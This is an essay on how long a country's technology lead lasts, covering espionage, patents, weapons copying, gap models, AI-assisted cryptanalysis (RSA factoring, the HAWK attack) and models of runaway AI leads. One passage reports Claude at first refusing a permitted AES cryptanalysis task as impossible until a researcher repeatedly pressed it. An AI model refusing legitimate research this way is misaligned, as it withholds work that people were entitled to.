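To keep a lead for decades, a country would need a technology that depends, as jet-engine blades do, on equipment its rivals cannot buy. The technology would also need enough civilian customers to pay for each new round of factories. China is better placed than the United States to meet those conditions in batteries and magnets. The United States and its allies would meet them most easily with a material that goes into chips, such as the heat-conducting insulator that Discovered Materials asked its language models to find. Chipmakers would put it into a product that already has the necessary suppliers, customers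 and pace of improvement.

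## How technical leads reach rivals

Rivals usually can't make a new technology until well after they learn how it works. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets got out. On average, rivals knew within 12 to 18 months what a firm had decided to develop, and within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail.

Rivals need time to copy a new technology. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes an earlier study of 48 new chemicals, drugs, electronic products and machines. On average, imitators needed about 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of the money. If a product took ten years to develop, and a rival started work a year after its launch, the rival would be ready about eight years after the innovator. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than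 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator, which would make the lead in this example under five years or over eleven. Unlike hostile states, these firms also shared a labour market and often suppliers.

Firms learn about each other's technology in several ways. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers in 130 American industries how well each one worked, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective):

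| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The scores are close together, so blocking one channel would probably leave a determined rival with others. The survey covered only legal methods.

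### Independent discovery

Scientists in different countries read the same journals and have similar instruments, so they often reach the same result independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and photography. Such coincidences are common, though the list doesn't give their share of all discoveries. In materials science, General Motors and Sumitomo both invented the neodymium magnet, and two groups reported the superconductor YRu3B2 in the same month.

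Independent research ranked first in the survey partly because it also helps firms understand what others have done. One manager told Levin and colleagues that working out a competitor's methods could help a firm's own research on something different. Learning this way favours rivals that already have good laboratories.

### Knowing that it can be done

A demonstration helps rivals even if the inventor reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a government thinks a $20 billion programme has a 10 percent chance of finding a room-temperature superconductor. The programme makes sense only if the government values the material at more than $200 billion. If another state then shows one working, the government might raise its estimate to 80 percent, and the material would need to be worth only a little more than $25 billion.

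Nobody has cleanly measured how much it helps rivals just to learn that a technology works or is worth developing. Mansfield came closest by estimating that rivals take 12 to 18 months to learn what a firm thinks is worth developing. Soviet planners learned from the Smyth Report which routes to the atomic bomb had worked, but the Soviet Union was also receiving stolen designs, so the report's effect is hard to isolate. Levin and colleagues found that firms that learned a lot from licences also learned a lot from patents, but their survey could not separate what firms learned from the patents themselves from the news that a technology was available.

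### Publications and patents

Science spreads between companies faster than patented technology does. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which uses citations to track this spread through the American economy, found that the most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. Scientists gain by publishing first, while a company may gain by disclosing as little as possible.

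Patents do little to stop imitation. Competitors had copied 60 percent of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 percent overall and about 30 percent for prescription drugs. They thought a patent would have made two unpatented products cheaper to copy, because the application would have disclosed the essential information.

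Published knowledge also helps only those who can read it. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and somebody who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from. Japanese translators at first had no words for much of the new machinery. The government commissioned a dictionary that supplied them, then paid for translations on a large scale. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

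Japan's exports shifted toward manufactures soon afterwards. In 1883, 25 years after the country opened to trade, about 80 percent of its exports were still primary products. By 1896 the share of manufactures had tripled to around 60 percent. To test whether the books had contributed, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals matched that of British patents. The match was close for textiles and poor for charcoal, which had gained little from British inventions. Between 1880 and 1910, an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster.

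The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translated books did, and on average it did not appear in regions whose languages had few technical books. This is good evidence that the translations mattered. But other changes may have helped the same industries. For example, Japan's new engineering college had begun graduating students around 1880.

A government can also close this channel, though doing so has drawbacks. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25 filed. To test whether this worked, Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, tracked words that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945. Until 1945, words from the secret patents were no more common in print than words from open ones. That year, the government lifted most of the orders, and use of the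 words from secret patents jumped in other patents and in books scanned by Google.

So the orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view for up to five years. The test cannot detect what spies learned, and Gross left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which leaked badly despite much tighter secrecy. The orders also slowed American research. Firms that had received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors were less likely to build on the patents that had stayed secret longest.

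### Skilled people

Britain's failed bans on emigration show how hard it is to keep skilled workers at home. Nazi Germany drove many of its skilled workers away. The economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patents in the fields of German Jewish chemists who had fled to the United States and in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from researchers who were new to those fields, so a few arrivals can have an effect well beyond their own work.

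The United States made a similar mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 officials accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him under surveillance for five years, then let him leave for China, where he built up the country's missile programme. He could not take documents with him, and some of his knowledge was out of date, but he knew how to organise the work and train people.

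### Trade and foreign investment

A country that buys machines gets the knowledge built into them, as China's solar companies did. When a foreign company opens a factory there, local workers also learn its methods and local suppliers have to meet its standards. The economists Wolfgang Keller and Stephen Yeaple estimated that learning from foreign-owned factories in the United States accounted for about 14 percent of American manufacturers' productivity growth between 1987 and 1996. They found weaker evidence that firms learned from imports.

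A country that leads in a technology has more control over sales and licensing than over most other ways the technology spreads, since it can refuse to sell. Refusing means losing the income, though, and companies often want the sale more than their governments do. In 2023 Ford announced that it would make lithium iron phosphate batteries in Michigan using technology licensed from CATL, China's largest battery maker. American companies now want manufacturing know-how from Chinese companies, which used to seek it from them.

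### Espionage

The best measurement of industrial espionage comes from East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a network of informants in Western companies. One of its databases survived the fall of the regime. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the keywords on 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989 to match them to industries. It then compares these flows with changes in each industry's total factor productivity gap between West and East Germany.

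An increase of one standard deviation in the information the Stasi stole narrowed an East German industry's productivity gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points. But the Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore re-estimated the effect using only informants who were already active when the period began, or using cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting, and got somewhat larger estimates. They also found that the stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, as one would expect if only East Germany had it.

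Most of the benefit East Germany got from stolen information came from relatively few high-quality items, and industries close to the West German level gained most. Industries that received more stolen information also did less research of their own. This fits the view of the historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files and judged its technical espionage a failure, partly because spying rules out the openness that science depends on.

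The total effect is less certain. The 2017 paper put the average productivity gap at 189 percent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying. The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimated that without the spying the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower. If the ratio was one third, it would have fallen to 29 percent. Even on the larger estimate, East Germany was still far behind after twenty years of very successful spying.

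### Captured and purchased equipment

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy. The designer Andrei Tupolev had one of the aircraft taken apart, and his version, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, less than five years after the first B-29. It used a similar engine that Soviet factories already had, rather than a copy, descended from an American design they had built under licence in the 1930s. In December 1947 the United States flew the B-47, a jet bomber that would make both aircraft obsolete.

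Similarly, Telefunken's engineers rebuilt the British magnetron within months of its capture but could not get it into night fighters until the war was nearly over. China bought an unfinished prototype of the Su-33, a Russian naval fighter, from Ukraine in about 2001 and first flew its own version, the J-15, in 2009.

Levin and colleagues surveyed managers, who found taking a product apart more useful for learning about products than about processes. The hard part of a new material is often the process for making it, so a sample would help a rival less than a captured aircraft would.

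### How long countries take

Several studies measure the combined effect of these channels. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, covers 31 technologies, including digital technology and renewable energy, in 139 countries and estimates an average lag of 41 years.

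These averages include many poor countries, so they are a poor guide to how quickly one great power would follow another. They are more useful for showing the difference between having a technology and using it widely. The WIPO paper finds that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) finds that the delay before a technology arrives has shrunk in poor countries relative to rich ones, while the gap in how widely people use it has grown. A rival that has acquired a new motor or battery may therefore still be far from matching the leader's gain in output, as Jeffrey Ding's theory would predict.

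### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 with ten heavy guns and turbine engines, and made every older battleship look obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship, the *Nassau*, in October 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's counterpart, the J-20, followed in 2017. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares the two cases to argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder and no longer saves time or money.

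Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity makes advanced weapons hard to copy. A weapon with ten parts has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and one with a thousand parts has almost 500,000. The F-4 fighter of the 1950s had about a thousand lines of software, while the F-22 has about 1.7 million. Stolen drawings can show where each part goes, but knowledge of which combinations fail is largely tacit. "What cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", according to a paper by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and others that Gilli and Gilli quote in War on the Rocks.

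Small errors also matter more than they used to. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli write that a single-engine fighter cannot tolerate even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure. They describe engine trouble with China's J-15, even though China had been able to study a nearly complete foreign aircraft. Turbine blades are the extreme case of this problem.

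The comparison between battleships and fighters is imperfect because Germany in 1906 was one of the most advanced industrial countries in the world, while China in 2005 was still fairly poor. That must explain some of the difference between three years and twelve, and a richer China should be faster. China has since developed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and replaced the Russian engines in the J-20 with its own. But these advances took two more decades of work and enormous spending, so they do not show that copying was easy.

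The argument from complexity applies more to weapons than to materials. A superconducting wire has few parts but is hard to make well. A rival that obtained the wire would still need a sensor, an aircraft, software that filters out the Earth's magnetism, and years of measurements at sea before it could use the wire to find submarines from the air.

### Money and reorganisation

Even a state that can build a weapon may be unable to use it well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises a book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes both the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate.

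Who benefits from an innovation depends on whether money or organisational change is the greater obstacle to adopting it. If it is expensive but fits existing forces, rich states adopt it and keep their position. Nuclear weapons were mostly like this, since an air force that already had bombers needed relatively little reorganisation to carry them. If an innovation is cheap but disruptive, established organisations may adopt it late, and newer ones gain. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which newer militant groups took up more readily than old ones with settled methods. States that can neither pay for an innovation nor reorganise to use it may look for an ally that can.

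By this reasoning, a better battery would spread quickly between armed forces, because drone units could use it without changing how they operate. Cheap submarine-detecting sensors would spread more slowly, because a navy would need new aircrews and analysts, and its submarine officers might resist a programme that threatened their budget. Organisational differences also explain why radar favoured Britain over Germany in 1940.

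### Where the two camps disagree

Gilli and Gilli disputed the idea that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that they benefit from research others have already paid for. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, China can save money by imitating American weapons and can build them faster and in larger numbers, though a backward state can waste this opportunity. Cheung (2010), in *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, expected growing resources and access to foreign technology to eventually make China a top-tier military power.

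Both camps accept that China has gained from foreign technology. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, attributed China's better weapons mostly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign components and know-how, some of it stolen. The camps disagree about whether such help becomes less useful as weapons become more complex. If it does, China's recent progress comes mainly from its own research and spending, and a smaller state could not repeat it. One test would be whether China spent much less than the United States to develop its fighters, but China does not publish the figures.

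Gilli and Gilli think the scarce resource is the industrial and scientific ability to make a new technology, while Horowitz thinks it is the money and flexibility to adopt one. He and the defence analyst Shahryar Pasandideh replied to their article in the same journal (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019). In an earlier dispute, published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Gilli and Gilli had used the size of militant groups to test his theory, and he answered that size was the wrong measure. The two accounts are compatible, since a state could be short of both the ability to make a technology and the means to adopt it. But it will be hard to forecast who will adopt a new technology until scholars agree on how to measure an organisation's ability to change.

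### A simple model of the gap

A short equation shows how these forces combine. Let G be the gap between leader and follower, in years of progress at the leader's normal pace. Each year the leader adds s to it by advancing, and the follower removes a fraction λ of it by copying:

change in G per year = s − λG

The gap stops changing when the follower copies as much each year as the leader adds, so it settles at s/λ. If the leader advances at its normal pace (s = 1) and the follower copies a quarter of what it lacks each year (λ = 0.25), the follower stays four years behind.

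| Case | s | λ | Gap settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| The leader speeds up by half | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 years |
| Secrecy slows copying by a fifth | 1 | 0.20 | 5 years |
| Secrecy slows both sides by a fifth | 0.8 | 0.20 | 4 years |
| The technology stops improving | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The fourth case shows why the harm Gross found from secrecy matters. If secrecy holds back the leader's researchers as much as its rival's, the leader gains nothing from it.

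In this model, a single breakthrough widens the gap only temporarily. If it widened a four-year gap to nine years, the gap would shrink to about 6.4 years after three years and 4.4 after ten. To stay further ahead, the leader would have to keep advancing faster or make copying harder.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in the use of a technology shrink by about 4 percent a year on average, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This puts λ for the newer technologies between 0.04 and 0.12, which would mean gaps of roughly 8 to 25 years. A great power should catch up faster than this worldwide average. SMIC reached the transistor density of a 2020 TSMC process in 2025, so if that five-year gap is stable, λ for Chinese chips is about 0.2 even under export controls.

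The model is heavily simplified. Its follower only copies and never invents or moves faster down the learning curve, so it can never overtake the leader, although Chinese battery makers did. Progress in the model is smooth, whereas a state either has a working superconducting wire or does not. The model also treats a year's gap as equally important in every technology, although it meant far more in chips than it would in batteries.

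The model also assumes that λ stays the same however far behind the follower is. The East German evidence contradicts this, since stolen information helped most in industries that were already close. Suppose a rival closes 25 percent of the gap each year while it is within seven years of the leader, but only 10 percent when it is further back, because it no longer has the suppliers and engineers to understand what it sees. A gap of four years would still be stable. But if a breakthrough widened the gap to nine years, the rival would close 0.9 years of it annually while the leader added one, and the gap would grow to ten years and stay there.

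## Whether AI would make a lead last longer

AI would lengthen a lead if it sped up the leader's research more than it sped up rivals' copying. Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and software, where AI has made both copying and independent discovery very fast. A new material still has to be made in furnaces and factories, so a lead in materials would shrink more slowly. To keep growing, a lead would need a continuing stream of advances, and one discovery in energy or materials would be unlikely to start one.

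### What the gap model implies

In the gap model, the follower's lag settles at s/λ years of progress at the leader's old pace, where s is the leader's pace and λ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year. Dividing by s gives a lag of 1/λ calendar years, which doesn't depend on the leader's pace.

| Case | s | λ | Lag in progress at the old pace | Lag in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
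| Before AI | 1 | 0.25 | 4 years | 4 |
| AI makes the leader ten times faster | 10 | 0.25 | 40 years | 4 |
| It also makes copying three times faster | 10 | 0.75 | 13 years | 1.3 |
| It makes copying ten times faster too | 10 | 2.5 | 4 years | 0.4 |

If AI speeds up only the leader, the follower is still four years behind, but in those four years the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in forty at the old pace. The larger gap would matter a great deal in undersea sensing, where a better sensor might find submarines that an older one would miss, but much less for a superconducting wire that already did its job.

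The gap would grow to about 12 years of progress at the old pace after one year and 27 after four. If the leader's pace then fell back to normal, the gap would shrink to about 12 years of progress after another four years.

The extra lead from a single discovery fades at a rate that depends only on λ. If λ is 0.25, half of it disappears in a little under three years. If AI raises λ to 2.5, half disappears in about three months.

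A tenfold speedup is a generous assumption for both sides, because AI speeds up only some of the work. If it makes half the leader's work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the leader's overall pace rises only 1.8-fold. Copying has slow parts too, as with the hypothetical material that needed 20 years to reach large-scale production. Without AI, a rival that started when the product went on sale could skip the five-year search and would need 15 years. If AI made the search instantaneous and cut qualification time by three quarters, the inventor and the rival would each need a little over 11 years, because skipping the search would no longer save the rival any time. The lead would fall from 15 years to 11, but it would stay at 15 if only the inventor had the AI.

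### Two factoring records in 16 days

Rivals will probably have similar tools. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. These models are only months behind the best American ones. Two laboratories that use similar models to study the same published research will often find the same thing.

Something close to this happened in September 2026 with RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key contains a very large number, the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with the key. For decades, researchers have tested RSA by trying to factor a published list of such numbers. The record had stood since February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), a database entry for one of the primes researchers have since found.

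On 3 September Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. Both had help from AI. Weis used idle graphics chips (Ivezic 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

The two results may not have been independent. Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis's project took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is roughly 1,100 chips running at once. If the ten days ended on 19 September, they began nearly a week after Lu's announcement. Weis may have planned the work earlier, or he may have been responding to the news that it could be done. In either case, he passed Lu after 16 days.

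Factoring research is about as easy to copy as any research. Both men adapted existing software, and a correct answer takes a fraction of a second to check. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, describes these as the result of faster engineering, not a mathematical breakthrough. It estimates that factoring the 2,048-bit numbers in common use would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record.

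### The attack on HAWK

A discovery gives almost no lead if its finder publishes it. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

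The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. It cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the published code is expected to take 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removes much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

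Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Anthropic had told them about it privately in June, so their decision took weeks. Everyone else could read the method and run the code on the day it came out.

If an intelligence agency had found the attack and kept it secret, it might have had to wait years to benefit, because nobody was using HAWK yet. Somebody else would probably have found the flaw too. Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack with Ludo Pulles, told Leiden University (2026) that only one modest step had been missing.

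RSA itself has a similar history. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same method in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT discovered it independently in 1977, so Britain's lead ended after four years even though nothing leaked. AI could shorten such intervals, because a rival no longer needs the right mathematician. The person who supervised the HAWK work at Anthropic, for example, was not an expert in that kind of cryptography.

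Anthropic's work on another cipher suggests that simply knowing a result exists will become more valuable. The company asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its kind. Claude at first refused, on the grounds that the task was impossible. After a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. A rival who had heard that somebody had succeeded would have known to keep trying. When an attempt costs $100,000, almost any government that hears such a rumour can afford one.

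Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was right. Checking a new material takes even longer, and a rival has to do its own checking unless it trusts the inventor's results.

### Technical secrets

A state that wants to keep a lead usually tries to keep the method secret. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from technological secrets, which concern how the physical world works. A good enough scientist can rediscover a technological secret, and in principle a good enough AI system can too. Such a system might suddenly work out information that the balance of power depends on, without spies or stolen blueprints.

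If AI could quickly rediscover secret techniques, governments would have serious trouble keeping them secret for decades. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and the design details of nuclear weapons indefinitely. A technique that took a weapons laboratory ten years to find in the 1960s might take an AI system a few weeks, because much more of the related physics has been published since.

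Process secrets are safer. Nobody can work out from published physics how far a ceramic core shifts in a particular foundry, because that depends on the foundry's furnace and moulds. Language models wrote poor recipes in Discovered Materials' test, and even a good recipe leaves out much of what a factory learns. AI is therefore more likely to reveal that a compound superconducts than how to make a thousand kilometres of it.

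Pat Fitch of Los Alamos also expects commercial secrecy to change. To get a patent, an inventor must publish the invention, and it must not have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. If anyone with an open-source AI tool has that skill, fewer inventions will qualify, and companies may rely more on trade secrets. For a new material, more of the knowledge would then be kept in factories, where it is harder to copy, and less would appear in public documents.

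### Computing power and access to models

The main argument that AI will lengthen leads is based on the unequal distribution of computing power. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States had more than five million graphics chips dedicated to AI in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Nvidia produces in 2026 have about 26 times the combined computing power of Huawei's. Nobody knows whether ten times as much computing power would let a state make discoveries decisively faster. If it would, perhaps only the United States and China could keep up, and other countries would fall further and further behind.

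The discoveries so far have cost little. ElementsClaw's screening took about $100 of chip time, the HAWK attack cost $100,000, and the 30 GPU-years behind the September record would cost a little under $1 million to rent. Most medium-sized countries could pay for any of these. But a state with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many projects of that size, and would probably find more in total. Its rivals could copy any one of its discoveries but might never catch up with all of them.

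AI companies' leads also tend to cover many fields at once. Pruet and colleagues note that models have usually improved in mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever reaches one threshold first may also reach many others first. That makes a continuing stream of discoveries more plausible than it was with earlier research tools.

Work done in a data centre is also harder for outsiders to notice. Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and inferred that the United States had a bomb project. Companies learn of rivals' plans partly because people talk and change jobs, which AI agents don't do. Pruet and colleagues think that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside.

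For a new material, this secrecy would end when production began, if not earlier. A pilot plant needs suppliers, building permits and staff, and satellites can photograph a large factory. In the hypothetical case above, a state that hid the search and the scale-up would still reveal its work during qualification or construction, and its rival would have some years to respond before mass production.

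Governments can also restrict who may use the best AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. An executive order issued that month also set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. If a model made research ten times faster, 30 days of exclusive use would produce about as much research as ten months of ordinary work. That would be a valuable head start, but a short one compared with the time it takes to build a factory.

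Restricting a rival's access to American AI models loses much of its effect when open-weight models are only months behind, because the rival can download a comparable one for free within months. Withdrawing a model from the market also denies it to the home country's own laboratories, and secrecy that slows both sides equally does not change the gap between them.

### When a lead feeds itself

The gap model assumes that being ahead does not help the leader go faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, drops that assumption and examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence would keep growing until the rival had no realistic way to catch up.

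The model has two blocs of countries and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it (deployment), and in the hardware to run it. Some versions add a gap in ordinary capital. Three loops can widen the gaps:

- Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use.
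- Better AI helps its developers build still better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

The first of these is easiest to follow if hardware is plentiful and the original head start has ended. Let G be the gap in quality and D the gap in deployment:

change in G per year = βD − λG

change in D per year = ρG − δD

Here β is how strongly deployment improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases deployment, and λ and δ are the rates at which the follower closes each gap. If λ and δ are positive, the lead shrinks toward zero when β × ρ is smaller than λ × δ and grows without limit when β × ρ is larger.

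Suppose λ is 0.25 and δ is 0.2, so their product is 0.05. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the follower eventually catches up. If both are 0.25, their product is about 0.06 and the lead grows, but only by 2.6 percent a year. At that rate it takes 26 years to double, so a lead that is self-reinforcing in theory can still make little difference for decades.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and other values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps between leader and follower closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the gap kept growing.

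Sytsma stresses that these shares depend on the ranges chosen for the model's parameters, so they are not probabilities. The rate at which AI quality feeds on itself was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 percent of the simulations had an intelligence explosion built in. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. In 80 of the other 82, the leader's income was paying for hardware that its rival could not match.

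Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one. Starting restrictions earlier generally helped more than imposing stronger ones later.

The model assumes that AI can do every job a person can, that each economy makes a single product, and that the blocs do not trade goods with each other. It leaves out alliances and war. It also assumes that copying does not speed up as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, some of the runaway leads would settle at a very large but finite size.

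The loops are much weaker for a breakthrough in energy or materials. Making batteries teaches a company to make better ones, but a superconducting wire does little to help anyone discover the next superconductor. The most likely connection to Sytsma's loops is through income. Halving the cost of energy would raise output by about 4 percent, and at the highest rate Sytsma considers, that would widen the leader's hardware lead by only about 0.4 percent a year. That small advantage fades if the loops are weak. If they are strong enough to sustain a lead, almost any head start would grow, so the breakthrough would matter mainly when the two blocs were otherwise level, because it would decide which one pulled ahead.

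### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, reaches a similar possibility by a simpler route. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI able to do all cognitive and physical work would let an economy turn output into more workers, and those workers into more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson uses this equation:

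output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

Y is output at the start and k is a constant, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose one bloc produces 60 percent of the world's output and grows at 6 percent in the first year, while the rest of the world produces 40 percent and grows at 4 percent. The larger bloc's share rises to 69 percent after ten years and 86 percent after fifteen. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60 percent.

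Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. Among the objections he raises is that countries that trade grow as one unit, so a leader needs more than half of world output to pull away from the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half by leading in AI, and compares this with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The comparison is weak, because on Maddison's figures Britain still had only 9 percent in 1870. His alternative, that the United States and its allies pull away together, is easier to believe, since they already produce more than half.

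Davidson finds the objection from diffusion the most convincing. Others can copy what the leader has to discover. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and their systems would teach workers in Germany to build new machines in German factories. To prevent diffusion, the US government would have to stop hackers and spies and block sales that made its own economy richer, and it could hardly keep every new device out of foreign hands. Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending existing controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in one country might also do it.

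A country could more easily stop one technology from spreading than all of them, but it would gain less by doing so. A single energy breakthrough raises output once, by a few percent, and then growth returns to roughly its old rate. A larger economy would pull away from smaller ones only if growth were already accelerating for other reasons.

Davidson also argues that a state could use a temporary lead to take resources that others then cannot have, such as patents, parts of the high seas or solar energy in space. This argument does not depend on accelerating growth in the same way. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so a state that captured most of the rest would stay dominant after its rivals had caught up technically. Forethought treats this as a prospect for a far more advanced economy, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. If a new superconductor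 needed a scarce element, a state with a five-year lead could buy up the best deposits before anyone else knew what they were worth. Governments can cancel foreign mining contracts, and high prices would lead prospectors to look for new deposits, so the advantage might last decades at most. It could still outlast the lead, even if the state made no further discoveries.

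## When a coming shift in power leads to attack

A state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight now, even if its rival plans no attack. That reason is strong only when the state expects to lose power quickly, and to lose a lot of it compared with the damage a war would do. Cheaper energy would shift power too little and too slowly to create a strong reason. A material that let one nuclear power find another's missile submarines could come much closer to creating one, and so could a false report of such a material.

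### Why states that want peace may still fight

War between rational governments is a puzzle because it destroys things that both sides could have shared. If a state has a 70 percent chance of winning a disputed oilfield, and both sides know it, a deal that gives it about 70 percent of the oil leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that such deals fail mainly because governments hide how strong or determined they are, or because they cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

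The lack of trust between states is a commitment problem, because no court can hold them to their promises. A state that grows stronger will ask for better terms, and its rival can see this coming. In Fearon's account, the declining state may fight to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear invasion and knows its rival's strength and aims perfectly.

A small example shows when a coming shift in power leads to attack. Two states dispute a stake worth 1 in each of two periods, or 2 in total. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war in the second period with probability p2. War costs the declining state c, and whoever wins a war now keeps the stake in both periods. In peacetime, the rising state proposes how to divide the stake.

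If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2·p1 − c. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole stake, 1. In the second period the rising state will offer only enough to make fighting pointless, which is p2 − c, or nothing if c is larger than p2. That leaves two cases:

- If p2 is larger than c, attack pays when 2·p1 − c > 1 + p2 − c. The costs cancel, which leaves p2 < 2·p1 − 1. Since c is smaller than p2, it is below 2·p1 − 1 as well.
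- If p2 is no larger than c, attack pays when 2·p1 − c > 1, so c < 2·p1 − 1. Since p2 is no larger than c, it is below that limit too.

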